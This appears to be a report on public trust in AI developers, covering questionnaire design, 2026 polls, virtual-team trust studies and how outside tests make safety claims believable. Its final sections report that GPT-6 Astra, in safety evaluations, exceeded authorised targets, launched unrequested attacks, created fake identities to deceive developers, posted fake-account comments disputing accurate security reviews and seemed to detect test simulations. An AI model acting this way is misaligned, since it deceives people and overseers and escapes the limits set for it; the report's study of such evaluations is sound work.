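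The final instrument had eight subscales, with alphas from 0.64 for the two items on politeness to 0.90 for the items on discrimination and on fair decisions. The risk items cover things a user might see in an answer, such as insults, stereotypes and false medical information. Tolsdorf and colleagues left out malicious uses because these go beyond a user's own conversations, so the instrument is a poor measure of trust in claims about cyberattacks or biological weapons. When they adapted a fairness scale from research on organisations, they also dropped the idea that people should have a voice in decisions, because it did not fit chatbots. That idea does apply to developers, and the retired teacher complained that she had no voice.

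### Where questionnaires mislead

None of these instruments measures whether people believe a developer's safety claims. The AIMS items about safety and control come closest, but a person can doubt a company's priorities and still believe a particular figure in its system card, as the compliance officer did. Besides a high alpha, a valid scale for safety claims would need, for example, scores that fall when respondents learn that a safety claim was false but change little when they learn that the chatbot has become worse at writing poems.

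Opinion polls often rely on a single question. Researchers can't calculate alpha for one item, but they can ask the same people again later and compare the answers. (Trust scores in the plastics company had a correlation of 0.75 between two measurements five months apart.) The choice of items can also change the conclusion. Bullock and colleagues measured trust in government with a single question and with an index that added two items about the government's power to regulate AI. People who reported more trust on the single question tended to support slowing down AI development less (a correlation of −0.28), but scores on the index were almost unrelated to that support (about −0.05).

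Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they read. AIMS respondents rated the statement "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" 4.9 out of 7 on average. The same statement with "oppose" in place of "support" averaged 3.4, but it would have averaged 3.1 if everyone had answered consistently. This small difference suggests that some people agreed with both. All eight PT-LLM-8 items describe something good about the model, so a habit of agreeing would raise both the trust score and alpha.

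Many respondents know little about the company they are asked about. For the AIMS questions about safety and control, Bullock and colleagues scored "no" as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7. A group of people who had never heard of OpenAI would therefore average 4, as would a group split evenly between firm believers and firm critics. Pollsters can avoid this by first asking whether people know the company and by reporting unsure respondents separately. Excluding unsure respondents also distorts the results, as with the Chinese survey whose main analysis excluded more than a third of valid respondents. The PT-LLM-8 study excluded people who neither used a model often nor relied on one, some of whom may avoid models because they distrust them.

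### Watching what people do

Researchers can also measure trust by the risks people take. Mayer and Davis cite a study in which veterinary surgeons were more willing to delegate risky tasks, such as giving an anaesthetic, to staff they trusted.

A hospital that sends a developer full patient records makes itself more vulnerable than one that removes the names first. But data sharing is weak evidence of trust if the user has never opened the privacy settings. An operator who lets a chatbot issue refunds without approval, or has a clerk check only one answer in ten, mostly shows trust in the model, not the developer. Checking can also reflect a professional rule, since a lawyer may have to verify every citation however much she trusts the tool. A researcher could measure trust in the developer by recording whether an operator repeats the developer's safety tests before accepting each new version.

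Continued use is the easiest behaviour to count but one of the hardest to interpret. Tolsdorf and colleagues note that sceptical users often keep using chatbots, and the cost of switching may be one reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a false safety claim would cost an operator €1 million, and that moving to an equally good supplier without that risk would cost €200,000. An operator that considers only expected cost will stay if it thinks the chance that the claim is false is below 20%.

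One operator might put the chance that the claim is false at 2% and another at 15%, and both would stay. If switching suppliers cost only €50,000, the threshold for leaving would fall to 5% and the more doubtful operator would leave. If it cost more than €1 million, even an operator certain that the claim was false would stay. Continued use is therefore better evidence of trust when leaving is cheap. Leaving is also ambiguous evidence of distrust, because a customer may leave over price or speed.

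An experiment could separate trust from these other motives. A researcher might offer operators two contracts for the same model, one of which costs more and adds regular inspections by an outside auditor. An operator willing to pay an extra €30,000 a year for the inspections is paying to rely less on the developer's word. The amount also depends on how much the operator has to lose, so the researcher should compare operators with similar stakes.

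### Measuring calibration

High scores and risky behaviour can show that people trust a developer, but not whether they are right to. A measure of calibration has to compare people's beliefs with the facts. A simple one is:

calibration score = share of true safety claims believed − share of false safety claims believed

A person scores 1 if they believe every true claim and no false ones, and 0 if they are equally likely to believe true and false claims. The table uses invented numbers for three people who each judge the same 50 claims, 40 true and 10 false.

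| Person | True claims believed | False claims believed | All claims believed | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 4 of 40 (10%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 10% | 0 |
| Believer | 36 of 40 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) | 90% | 0 |
| Well-calibrated judge | 34 of 40 (85%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 70% | 0.75 |

The believer is no better than the sceptic at telling true claims from false ones, but a survey of average trust would rank the believer first. The believer is right about 37 claims and the sceptic about 13 only because most of the claims are true. An advertising campaign that turned sceptics into believers would raise average trust from 10% to 90% and leave the calibration score at 0.

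Forecasters use "calibrated" differently, to describe people whose stated probabilities match how often they are right. By that standard, someone who gave each of the 50 claims an 80% chance of being true would be perfectly calibrated, even with no idea which ones were false. The score in the table is closer to what Lee and See call resolution.

The score also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. A person who believes 60% of true claims and no false ones scores 0.6, as does a person who believes every true claim and 40% of the false ones. If the claims are about safeguards against biological weapons, the second person's mistakes could be far more dangerous.

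The main difficulty is knowing which claims are true. In an experiment, researchers can invent the developers, decide which claims are false and give participants test reports and records of past promises to judge by. With real developers, they can use only claims that outsiders have tested or that events have settled, which excludes most claims about conduct inside the company. Few of those claims may have been proven false, and with only ten false claims, believing one more lowers the score by 0.10. If researchers counted every claim as true until someone disproved it, people would lose points for rightly doubting a false claim that nobody had yet exposed.

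## How far are AI developers trusted today?

About three-quarters of US adults polled in September 2026 said they distrusted the leaders of AI companies. Results from other countries vary widely.

### American polls in 2026

Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 American adults online in the four days to 20 September 2026, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent AI from causing serious harm to society. Asked about slowing down AI development, 55% said it would be a good thing, 13% said it would be a bad thing, and the rest were unsure or did not answer. Such worry is not quite the same as disbelief, since someone who believed a developer's truthful report that its safeguards were incomplete might well be worried too.

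Reuters and Ipsos polled again in October and November, but news outlets mostly reported results about the government and AI's effects. In October, 57% of registered voters said the Trump administration had not taken AI's risks seriously enough, or at all, and 54% said the same of Congress, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. In November, 56% disapproved of the president's handling of AI and 26% approved, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

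In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). The article also reports that a "vast majority" wanted to require the companies to meet independent safety benchmarks even if that slowed development, but it gives no percentage.

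Nearly eight in ten Quinnipiac respondents favoured slowing or stopping AI development to understand the safety risks better. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll a week earlier, 55% said a slowdown would be good. The gap probably reflects differences between the polls more than a change in opinion. Quinnipiac's question included a reason for the slowdown and counted people who wanted to stop altogether, and about a third of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents took no side.

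In November, Pew Research Center asked Americans how much confidence they had in tech company leaders to act in the public's best interests. *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026) reports that 33% had confidence, a lower share than for the other groups in the survey. That 33% consists of 4% who had a great deal of confidence and 29% who had a fair amount (*One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds*, 2026). But "tech company leaders" includes people who run phone makers and online shops as well as AI developers.

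### Named companies and executives

CNBC and the research firm Generation Lab asked Americans aged 18 to 34 about nine technology leaders, according to TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026). More than two-thirds did not trust the heads of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir or SpaceX to expand the use of AI responsibly (Common Dreams, 2026). More than three in four distrusted Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and roughly 70% distrusted OpenAI's Sam Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026). That article does not give the sample size, and in a small sample the gap of five or six points between Amodei and the other two could be chance.

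An earlier poll by the advisory firm Veleonis and the polling company co/efficient ranked the same three men in a different order. It surveyed 1,566 registered voters by text message and landline from 2 to 4 May. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) reports net ratings (the share of people with a positive view minus the share with a negative one) of −33 for Amodei, −51 for Altman and −66 for Zuckerberg.

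Amodei may be less well known. Suppose 12% of people view an executive positively, 45% view him negatively and 43% have no opinion. His net rating is −33. If a pollster asks the same people whether they trust him, many of the 43% may say no because they have no reason to say yes. More people could then say they distrust a little-known executive than a well-known, unpopular one. This is only one possible explanation, because the two polls also differed in their dates, questions and age groups.

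Veleonis also asked which of eight large technology and AI companies voters trusted most to develop AI responsibly. Google came first with 10%, while 59% chose none or were unsure. Veleonis sells companies advice on public opinion, so it benefits when companies worry about their reputations.

### Anthropic's own survey

The largest of these surveys comes from an AI developer and is reported in *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026). The polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over online between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 19% for state and local government, 20% for the federal government, 20% for international bodies and 43% for independent experts.

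Anthropic is an interested party because it sells AI models, commissioned the survey and decided which results to publish. It had little reason to exaggerate distrust of its own industry, but it also campaigns for mandatory independent testing of the most capable models, and evidence that the public wants outside control helps that campaign. YouGov did the fieldwork and weighting, which reduces the risk of a skewed sample but not the risk that questions were chosen selectively.

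The 15% figure also doesn't measure belief in AI companies' safety claims, since a person could believe a system card and still object to the developer having the final say.

None of these polls separately reports how much software engineers, or people who buy AI for a business, trust AI companies. Anthropic compared occupations on fear of becoming mentally dependent on AI, but published no such comparison for trust in these companies. The national figures are a poor substitute. Pirson and Malhotra found that people with different connections to an organisation care about different qualities in it. An engineer who has lost a week's work to an unannounced model change also has experience of the developer that most voters lack.

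### Outside the United States

In *User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries*, Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 11,259 people in autumn 2024. The respondents all used at least one smart or AI-driven technology every day, such as a chatbot, a smartwatch or a robot vacuum cleaner. They rated their trust in "tech companies developing AI (e.g. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, IBM)" and in "the social media giants" from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The table gives the average ratings and the company that recruited the respondents.

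| Country | AI developers | Social media giants | Recruiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 4.59 | 4.03 | Dynata |
| South Africa | 4.37 | 3.76 | Dynata |
| Japan | 3.93 | 3.45 | Dynata |
| Portugal | 3.84 | 3.32 | Dynata |
| Australia | 3.64 | 3.10 | Dynata |
| United States | 3.44 | 3.02 | Dynata |
| Finland | 3.21 | 2.86 | Norstat |
| Italy | 3.16 | 2.73 | Norstat |
| Poland | 3.16 | 2.86 | Norstat |
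| France | 3.15 | 2.74 | Norstat |
| Germany | 3.06 | 2.46 | Norstat |
| Ireland | 2.97 | 2.45 | Norstat |

Only Brazil and South Africa averaged above 4, the midpoint of the scale. The United States ranked sixth, ahead of six European countries, so trust among Americans is low but not unusually so.

The ranking needs some caution, however, because Norstat recruited the respondents in the six lowest-ranked countries and Dynata in the six highest. Norstat's respondents were also older, with national averages of 49 to 52 years, compared with 37 to 47 for Dynata's. Differences in recruiter or age could explain some of the gap between Portugal and Italy, for instance. But Dynata recruited in both Brazil and the United States, so the recruiter can't explain the gap between them, which at 1.15 points is almost five times the whole range among Norstat's countries.

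The American average of 3.44 on a seven-point scale is hard to compare with the 74% of people who told Quinnipiac they felt distrust, although the average looks milder. The twelve-country study also surveyed users about companies, while Quinnipiac polled all adults about the companies' leaders two years later.

Most Britons have a negative opinion of AI firms, but tobacco and gambling firms are far less popular, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*

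### Do people doubt the developers' skill or their motives?

Pew's wording comes closest to a question about benevolence, since a leader who acts in the public's best interests has to care about the public. Quinnipiac's question could refer to any kind of trust. The Reuters/Ipsos question is also ambiguous, since a company may do too little to prevent harm because it doesn't know how or because safety would cost too much.

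Indirect evidence suggests motives matter a lot to trust in AI developers. In the Veleonis poll, 54% of voters named Google the company they trusted most for online search, but only 10% named it for responsible AI. Many people who think highly of Google's engineering evidently don't extend that opinion to its conduct with AI.

Three-quarters of Anthropic's respondents also said AI was at least as good as humans at research. When asked to choose three measures that would make AI development serve humanity, they most often chose making companies legally liable for harm (47%) and putting safety ahead of growth (44%). Both measures would change companies' incentives more than their abilities, which suggests that respondents doubt companies' motives more than their competence. The high trust in independent experts suggests the same, because AI companies employ many experts who are not independent.

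This evidence is only suggestive, because people who admire a company's products may doubt its skill at safety work or have no opinion on it. Legal liability would also punish an honest but careless company.

### Older distrust of technology firms and government

In a social media post that Common Dreams quotes, Amodei called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and said its causes went back decades, with AI "just the latest iteration". He wrote that people "always suspect that we are cooking up some new way to screw them over." Amodei runs an AI company, and AI companies are much less to blame if his explanation is right.

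Some of the evidence supports him. The 15% in Anthropic's survey dates from 2025, so the security incidents of summer 2026 can't have caused it. Government bodies did only four or five points better. Americans are also wary of social media companies. Pew Research Center's *How did the midterm polls perform?* (2026) reports that 69% say these companies have too much power and influence in politics.

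People don't distrust all technology companies equally. In the Veleonis poll, the older companies Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft had an average net rating of about +20, while Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and X/xAI were between −20 and −42. Anthropic has never run a social network, but people may be applying what they learned from Facebook to a newer company they know little about. However, respondents in all twelve countries in the 2024 study rated AI developers higher on average than the social media giants, even though Google was an example in both questions.

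An opinion article in IPS Journal argues that confidence in AI depends heavily on confidence in government. It cites the 2026 Edelman Trust Barometer, an international survey in which 39% of Americans trusted their government to do what is right. At least half of people trusted theirs in South Korea, India, Nigeria and Sweden, where people are more excited about AI than Americans are. But these four countries differ from the United States in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish that confidence in AI depends on confidence in government.

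Many people in the United States want the government involved in AI but don't trust it to regulate AI well. In Anthropic's survey, 71% wanted government involvement in developing and regulating AI, but only 20% trusted the federal government to make the decisions. Veleonis found that 58% of voters favoured more federal regulation, while 83% distrusted Congress to regulate AI responsibly. The law firm's partner could use a developer she distrusted because she trusted the data protection authority. A government safety certificate might not reassure someone who trusts neither the company nor the regulator.

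Low trust in AI developers is not evidence that they are untrustworthy. IPS Journal also reports that the share of Americans who thought genetically modified foods were safe fell to 27% by 2020, although about 88% of scientists in a survey by the American Association for the Advancement of Science considered them safe. AI differs because some of the warnings about it have come from researchers inside the industry.

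### Heavy use and low trust

Many people who distrust AI companies still find AI useful. An ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll in October 2026 found that 57% of Americans thought AI was bad for society, but 50% thought it was good for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The twelve-country study gives more direct evidence. Everyone in it used smart or AI-driven technology daily, yet average trust in developers was below the midpoint of the scale in ten countries.

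About 6% of Anthropic's respondents used AI every day both at work and in their personal lives. These heavy users trusted every institution in the survey, including AI companies, more than the general public did, and were less likely to want AI development slowed or stopped. Experience with AI may have reassured them, but they were also far more likely to be early adopters of new technology, so they may have been more trusting to begin with. Despite their greater trust, 74% of them supported government involvement, compared with 71% of all respondents.

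These heavy users tend to be young, yet young Americans are more negative about AI than older ones. In the October poll, 65% of people under 30 called it bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. Both findings can be true because these daily users are a small minority even among the young.

Distrust seems to keep some people from using chatbots, but pollsters have recorded this as distrust of the product rather than the developer. Among American adults who don't use chatbots, 76% said that not trusting the accuracy of the answers was at least a minor reason, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans followed the 2026 midterm results* (2026). A developer could win over some of these people with a more accurate model without changing their opinion of the company.

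## How does trust form between people who never meet?

Most people who use a chatbot will never speak to anyone who works for its developer. In the 1990s, researchers began to study virtual teams, international project teams in which many colleagues never met. These studies offer some of the closest evidence on how strangers come to trust each other at a distance, although team members need one another in a way that a developer and a customer don't.

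### What a meeting supplies

When people meet, they judge each other's sincerity partly from facial expressions and hesitation in the voice, although they are worse at spotting lies than they believe. Meetings also give people a shared history and make small offences easy to repair. A colleague who is rude in the morning can apologise over lunch, before the remark turns into a grievance. A developer that changes its model overnight can't meet each of its millions of users to repair any offence the change causes.

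Bos, Olson and colleagues (2002), in *Effects of Four Computer-Mediated Communications Channels on Trust Development*, tested what happens to trust when people can't meet. They put 198 strangers, mostly students, into groups of three to play an investment game for money. In each of 30 rounds, every player received 30 tokens worth one cent each. The game doubled the value of any tokens a player kept. It tripled the value of tokens put in a common fund, but all three players shared the fund equally, no matter who had contributed. The table shows what each player earned in a round if all three invested all their tokens or all three kept them.

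| Players who invest | Each investor earns | Each player who keeps earns |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90 | – |
| 2 | 60 | 120 |
| 1 | 30 | 90 |
| 0 | – | 60 |

The group did best when everyone invested, but each player always earned 30 tokens more by keeping their tokens. Every five rounds, the highest earner also received a 90-token bonus, split in a tie, which added to the temptation to keep tokens. If everyone else invested everything, a player who held back a single token would earn one more token from it and take the whole bonus instead of a third, a gain of 61 tokens.

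After every fifth round, the players could talk face to face, by video, by telephone or by text chat. Groups that used text chat earned significantly less than the others. Video and telephone groups eventually cooperated about as well as groups that met face to face, but they took longer to do so, which Bos and colleagues call delayed trust. Their trust was also more fragile. Their cooperation fell further in the rounds after each discussion, typically because one player broke the agreement and the others retaliated. The main comparison includes only 62 groups, so it could have missed small differences between face-to-face, video and telephone groups.

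Cheap telephones worked about as well for building trust as an elaborate video system that let players make eye contact, so hearing a voice may give people much of what they need from a meeting. Olson and Olson (2000) describe a similar ranking, with face-to-face contact first, followed by the telephone, text chat and email. In experiments, people who used email mostly acted in their own interest. AI developers mostly communicate through blog posts and in-app notices, which often don't let the reader reply.

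Distance seems to affect how people treat a partner even when they use the same technology. In *Why Distance Matters* (Bradner and Mark, 2002), people worked with a partner by video or instant messaging. Those who believed their partner was in a distant city cooperated less at first and were more likely to deceive their partner than those who believed their partner was in the same city.

The topic of conversation matters too. Bos and colleagues barred their players from purely social talk. In related experiments, strangers who first got acquainted by text chat did nearly as well as people who had met in person.

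### Teams in different countries

Jarvenpaa, Knoll and Leidner (1998), in *Is Anybody Out There?*, followed 75 teams for eight weeks. Each team had four to six members living in different countries. Two weeks of trust-building exercises changed how members saw one another's ability, benevolence and integrity.

In the early phases, perceived integrity predicted trust within a team best and perceived benevolence worst, as Mayer and colleagues had expected. The effect of perceived ability weakened over time, perhaps because members soon knew who was capable and then cared more about who did the work. The members' own propensity to trust had the same effect throughout. If the pattern holds for companies, a new AI developer would lose more trust by breaking an early promise than by seeming indifferent to its users.

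Jarvenpaa and colleagues also read the emails of the three teams with the most trust and the three with the least. Members of the trusting teams took the initiative, agreed who would do what and by when, and sent each other detailed comments. The other three teams did little of this. Six teams are too few to establish what caused the trust, and people may write more helpful emails to colleagues they already trust. A study of 53 virtual project teams, *The Joint Relationships of Communication Behaviors and Task Interdependence on Trust Building* (2009), likewise found that members of teams that wrote more about the task trusted each other more halfway through their projects.

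Jarvenpaa and Leidner's *Communication and Trust in Global Virtual Teams* (1999), a series of case studies, found that members of such teams may trust one another almost from the start, but that this early trust appeared to be "very fragile and temporal". A developer whose first model impresses people may have won this kind of trust, and could lose it in one bad month.

### Trusting first and revising later

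Strangers sometimes trust each other from the start, which is hard to explain if people have to earn trust little by little. In 1996 Debra Meyerson, Karl Weick and Roderick Kramer called this swift trust and explained it by looking at temporary groups such as film crews, whose members must start work before they know anything about one another. A camera operator, for example, trusts a sound engineer she has just met as much as she trusts sound engineers in general, and can revise her opinion once she has heard his recordings.

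In 1998, Harrison McKnight, Larry Cummings and Norman Chervany gave a broader account of initial trust, tracing it to a person's general disposition to trust, the category in which the person places the stranger, and institutions such as contracts and laws that make trusting safer. A new chatbot user probably places the developer in a category too. If she groups it with "big tech", she will expect from it what she has learned to expect from social media companies, but she may expect something better if she groups it with "scientists".

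Robert, Dennis and Hung (2009), in *Individual Swift Trust and Knowledge-Based Trust in Face-to-Face and Virtual Team Members*, tested whether people base trust first on a person's category and later on their behaviour. In the study, 203 business students took a fake perception test and were all told that they were "grounding oriented". They then read descriptions of three fictional classmates, one of whom, Tom, had the same label, and rated their trust in each. Next they read two weeks of messages from a group project. Jane kept her promises but made mistakes. Peter did good work late and showed no concern for the team. Tom cared about everybody but was neither skilled nor reliable. The students then rated all three again. The table gives the strength of each influence on trust as a standardised coefficient, where 0 means no effect.

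| Influence on trust | Before reading the messages | After reading them |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition to trust | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Bias towards people with the same label | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Perceived ability | – | 0.42 |
| Perceived integrity | – | 0.30 |
| Perceived benevolence | – | 0.14 |

A meaningless label slightly affected students' trust in their classmates while they knew nothing about how those classmates behaved. After they had read the messages, neither the label nor their own disposition made a detectable difference. However, students who had been willing to rely on a classmate at the beginning were more willing to do so at the end (a coefficient of 0.22), possibly because their first opinion influenced how they read the messages.

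Some students read messages presented as emails, and others read the same words presented as conversations in meetings. After reading everything, the email group rated the project as riskier, with an average of 4.17 against 3.75 for the meeting group. In Mayer and colleagues' model, this higher perceived risk can discourage people from relying on a colleague even if they trust that colleague as much as before.

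The students learned all this about their classmates within 45 minutes. Users see much less of an AI developer's behaviour, and most of what they see is the product. When it comes to safeguards against rare dangers, users may never get beyond the first stage, and may keep trusting or distrusting the developer based on how they categorize it.

### Written records

*Does trust matter more in virtual teams?* (Breuer, Hüffmeier and Hertel, 2016) combined 52 studies of 12,615 people in 1,850 teams. Trust correlated with performance at 0.33 in virtual teams and 0.22 in teams that met in person. Squaring these correlations shows that trust was associated with about 11% of the variation in performance in virtual teams and 5% in teams that met. The correlation was weaker in teams that documented their interactions (0.20) than in teams that did not (0.29).

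Breuer and colleagues reason that distance makes teamwork riskier and that records reduce that risk. If a colleague denies agreeing to something, the others can look it up. On this reading, records let a team work well with less trust, though they may not make people trust one another more. However, the figures are correlations, so success could also build trust.

A dated public log of model changes would let the pharmacy chain's compliance officer prove that his supplier had given less notice of a change than it promised. He would not have to trust anyone at the developer, provided that the developer couldn't quietly edit the log.

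### Trust through institutions

In 1986 the sociologist Lynne Zucker distinguished three sources of trust: past dealings, a shared background, and formal institutions such as professional licences, insurance and regulation. She argued that in the United States between 1840 and 1920, immigration, movement within the country and unstable businesses disrupted the first two, and institutions increasingly took their place. For example, a newcomer to a city can trust a doctor she has never met because the doctor has a licence.

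Users of an AI model are in a similar position to the newcomer, but few countries license companies to build language models. Users have to rely on weaker institutions, such as general consumer law and voluntary audits.

In 1987, Susan Shapiro, another sociologist, pointed out a difficulty with institution-based trust. People who can't watch those who act for them rely on guardians such as auditors and regulators, but they can't watch the guardians either. If they appoint a second guardian to supervise the first, they have to trust the second. The law firm's partner who distrusted her AI supplier relied on only one guardian, the data protection authority. If she came to doubt the authority, she could look to the courts that review its decisions, but at some point she would have to trust someone without being able to check on them.

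### The people who represent a system

In *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), Anthony Giddens described how people trust "expert systems", bodies of technical knowledge, such as aviation or medicine, that most people depend on but cannot assess. (The AI programs called expert systems are unrelated.) People encounter such a system at "access points", where someone represents it to them. Airline passengers know little about aircraft maintenance, but they can see that the cabin crew are calm. They mainly trust aviation rather than a particular steward, but a frightened or careless steward could damage that trust.

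Giddens also observed that experts keep much of their work out of sight. Surgeons, for example, don't discuss their mistakes in front of patients. Some of the reassurance people get at an access point therefore depends on what they don't see there.

An AI developer has several possible access points. Its executives are the most visible, but few users ever get an answer from one, and the 2026 polls suggest that many Americans start out distrusting them. Researchers who post publicly are more like colleagues in a virtual team. They can answer strangers' questions and admit an error the same day, and people who read them for years build a history with them. But their readers are mostly other engineers, and a researcher may not know what managers have decided or be free to discuss it.

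Support staff could offer the retired chemistry teacher the informal repair of trust she has missed. They would need the authority to change a decision, since an apology followed by another refusal might annoy her more than hearing nothing.

Customers can read a company's documentation and status pages without meeting anyone who works there. A status page lists a service's outages, which customers also notice themselves, so they can compare the page with their own experience many times a year. Someone who finds it accurate may begin to believe other things the company publishes. That would be a weak inference, because a company might report every outage knowing that customers would notice an omission, and still be careless with safety tests that customers never see.

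### The model as the point of contact

Many users never deal with these people or pages. Someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a day has 3,650 exchanges a year with the model and perhaps none with the company, so the model is her main access point to the developer.

Users can learn much less about safety from an AI model than passengers can from a flight steward. The steward is on the plane too and has heard its engines hundreds of times, so her calm is some evidence that nothing is wrong. A model's friendly tone is no evidence about the developer's safety work, because the developer can train a model to be warmer without making anything safer. The model has no direct access to the company's internal discussions, so its explanation of why a safeguard blocked a question may be a plausible guess. Operators can also give a model a new name and personality, so a customer chatting with her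 pharmacy's assistant might not know which developer she is relying on.

In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 270 American Reddit users saw a page with a built-in AI assistant that displayed either one function or three, with or without a short explanation of its output. Participants who found the assistant more humanlike also thought it more benevolent. They did not reliably rate it higher on integrity or ability after the analysis controlled for how intelligent they thought it was. But the experiment didn't vary how humanlike the assistant was, so people who liked it for some other reason may have rated it as both more humanlike and more benevolent.

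If this impression carried over to the company, users would credit the developer with goodwill because its product is polite. There is little evidence on whether this happens. Mao and colleagues asked about the assistant, not its maker. In the AIMS survey, people who trusted the makers of AI usually trusted AI systems too. Trust might have spread from the systems to the makers, but it could equally have spread the other way, or both kinds of trust could reflect a general attitude to technology. The protests over GPT-4o also showed that people can be fond of a model without feeling goodwill towards its maker.

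To test whether a chatbot's friendliness affects trust in its developer, researchers could give one group a warm chatbot for a month and another group a curt one with equally accurate answers, then ask both groups whether they believe the developer's promise to delete their conversations. If the warm group believed the promise more, friendliness would have raised their trust in it, even though a chatbot's manner has no bearing on whether the developer deletes conversations.

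A related worry is that a model might speak too well of its maker. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. It says Claude should assess Anthropic's conduct, products and policy positions as candidly as anything else, though Claude may consider harm that its own behaviour could cause the company. OpenAI's comparable document, the Model Spec, tells the company's models not to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself.

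Outsiders can partly check whether a model follows guidelines against favouring its developer. They could describe the same broken promise to it a hundred times, changing only the company's name, and see whether its answers are more lenient when the company is its developer. But a model that passes this test can criticise only what it has information about, and the developer decides how much to publish. The model's frankness could even lead users to trust the developer too much, if they assume the company is equally frank.

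### Unequal parties

Members of a project team depend on one another, so if one stops answering emails, they all get a worse result, including him. In the investment game, the other two players soon retaliated against anyone who cheated. An individual user has no comparable way to retaliate. If she pays $20 a month to a company with a yearly revenue of $10 billion, cancelling would reduce that revenue by about one forty-millionth, while she might lose a month's work because of a change to the model.

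Power also matters inside teams. *Power and Trust in Global Virtual Teams* criticises research on virtual teams for considering it too little.

Some of the findings probably still apply despite the inequality between users and developers. The students who moved from judging people by category to judging them by behaviour never dealt with Tom, Jane or Peter. Users can likewise judge a developer they have no influence over, if they can see how it behaves. The lessons from the trusting teams' emails are harder to apply, because those team members answered one another, while a developer may never reply to a user, however much initiative the user takes.

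A large customer, such as a pharmacy chain, has more power over a developer than an individual user does, because the developer will answer its emails. Individual users get some of the same power when they act together. A developer can ignore one customer who cancels, but it would notice if 100,000 cancelled in the same week.

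## What makes a developer's safety claim believable?

Outsiders have to judge an AI developer largely by what it publishes, and almost every developer publishes the claim that its models are safe enough to use. The claim alone gives outsiders almost no help in telling a careful developer, whose tests support it, from a careless one that makes it to attract customers.

### How far evidence should change a belief

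Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the size of the change. Call a developer "safe" if its model's risks are as low as it claims, and "unsafe" if they are higher. Then:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(claim | safe) / P(claim | unsafe)

The prior odds are the odds that the developer is safe before considering the claim, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it. P(claim | safe) is the probability that a safe developer would make the claim, and P(claim | unsafe) is the probability that an unsafe one would. If the two probabilities are equal, their ratio is 1 and the claim should not change the odds.

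Suppose, with invented numbers, that a customer starts at even odds that a developer is safe. She thinks 99% of safe developers would say their model is safe, and so would 90% of unsafe ones. Hearing the claim moves her odds to 0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1 to 1, or about 52%. Suppose instead that outside testers examine the model, and that a safe developer's model has a 95% chance of passing and an unsafe developer's has a 20% chance. A pass moves her odds to 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75 to 1, or about 83%.

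The table adds a failed test and a more distrustful customer, who starts at 10%.

| Evidence (invented numbers) | P if safe | P if unsafe | Belief that started at 50% | Belief that started at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer says the model is safe | 0.99 | 0.90 | 52% | 11% |
| Model passes an outside test | 0.95 | 0.20 | 83% | 35% |
| Model fails an outside test | 0.05 | 0.80 | 6% | 1% |

After one passed test, the distrustful customer still reasonably thinks the developer is probably unsafe. About three-quarters of Americans say they distrust the leaders of AI companies, so a developer shouldn't expect one good audit to win most of them over. A second pass would raise the customer's confidence that the developer is safe from 35% to about 71%, but only if the second testers could catch problems that the first ones missed. Repeating the same test would add little.

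Precise claims can be more informative than vague ones because they are riskier for an unsafe developer to make. Such a developer can call its safeguards "strong" without much fear of contradiction. But if it says that a safeguard blocks at least 98% of a published list of requests, anyone with an account can check by sending the list.

### A company's test and a government's test

In September 2026 outsiders could compare the two kinds of evidence for a single model. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls Astra the company's most aligned model. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI had built a test that gave models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether they went beyond the target they were authorised to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that customers get, did so 48% of the time, and Astra 0%.

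Twenty-five days later, the UK's AI Security Institute published results that looked much worse. In its simulations, Astra carried out attacks that nobody had asked for, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers and posted comments from fake accounts disputing accurate security reviews. The Next Web reported that, with OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers switched off, Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

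Both sets of results could be accurate, because the tests gave the model different tasks. A weakness of the institute's test is that Astra often appeared to detect the simulation, and it might behave better when the targets are real. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment testing, still found the behaviour concerning because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it also attacked targets it had described as real.

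A reader who saw only the 0% figure would have been too confident that Astra stays within its limits. OpenAI designed that test, and a developer that can choose among many tests can usually find one on which its model does well, whether or not the model is safe. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes outside evaluations by the AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour.

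### When talking about safety backfires

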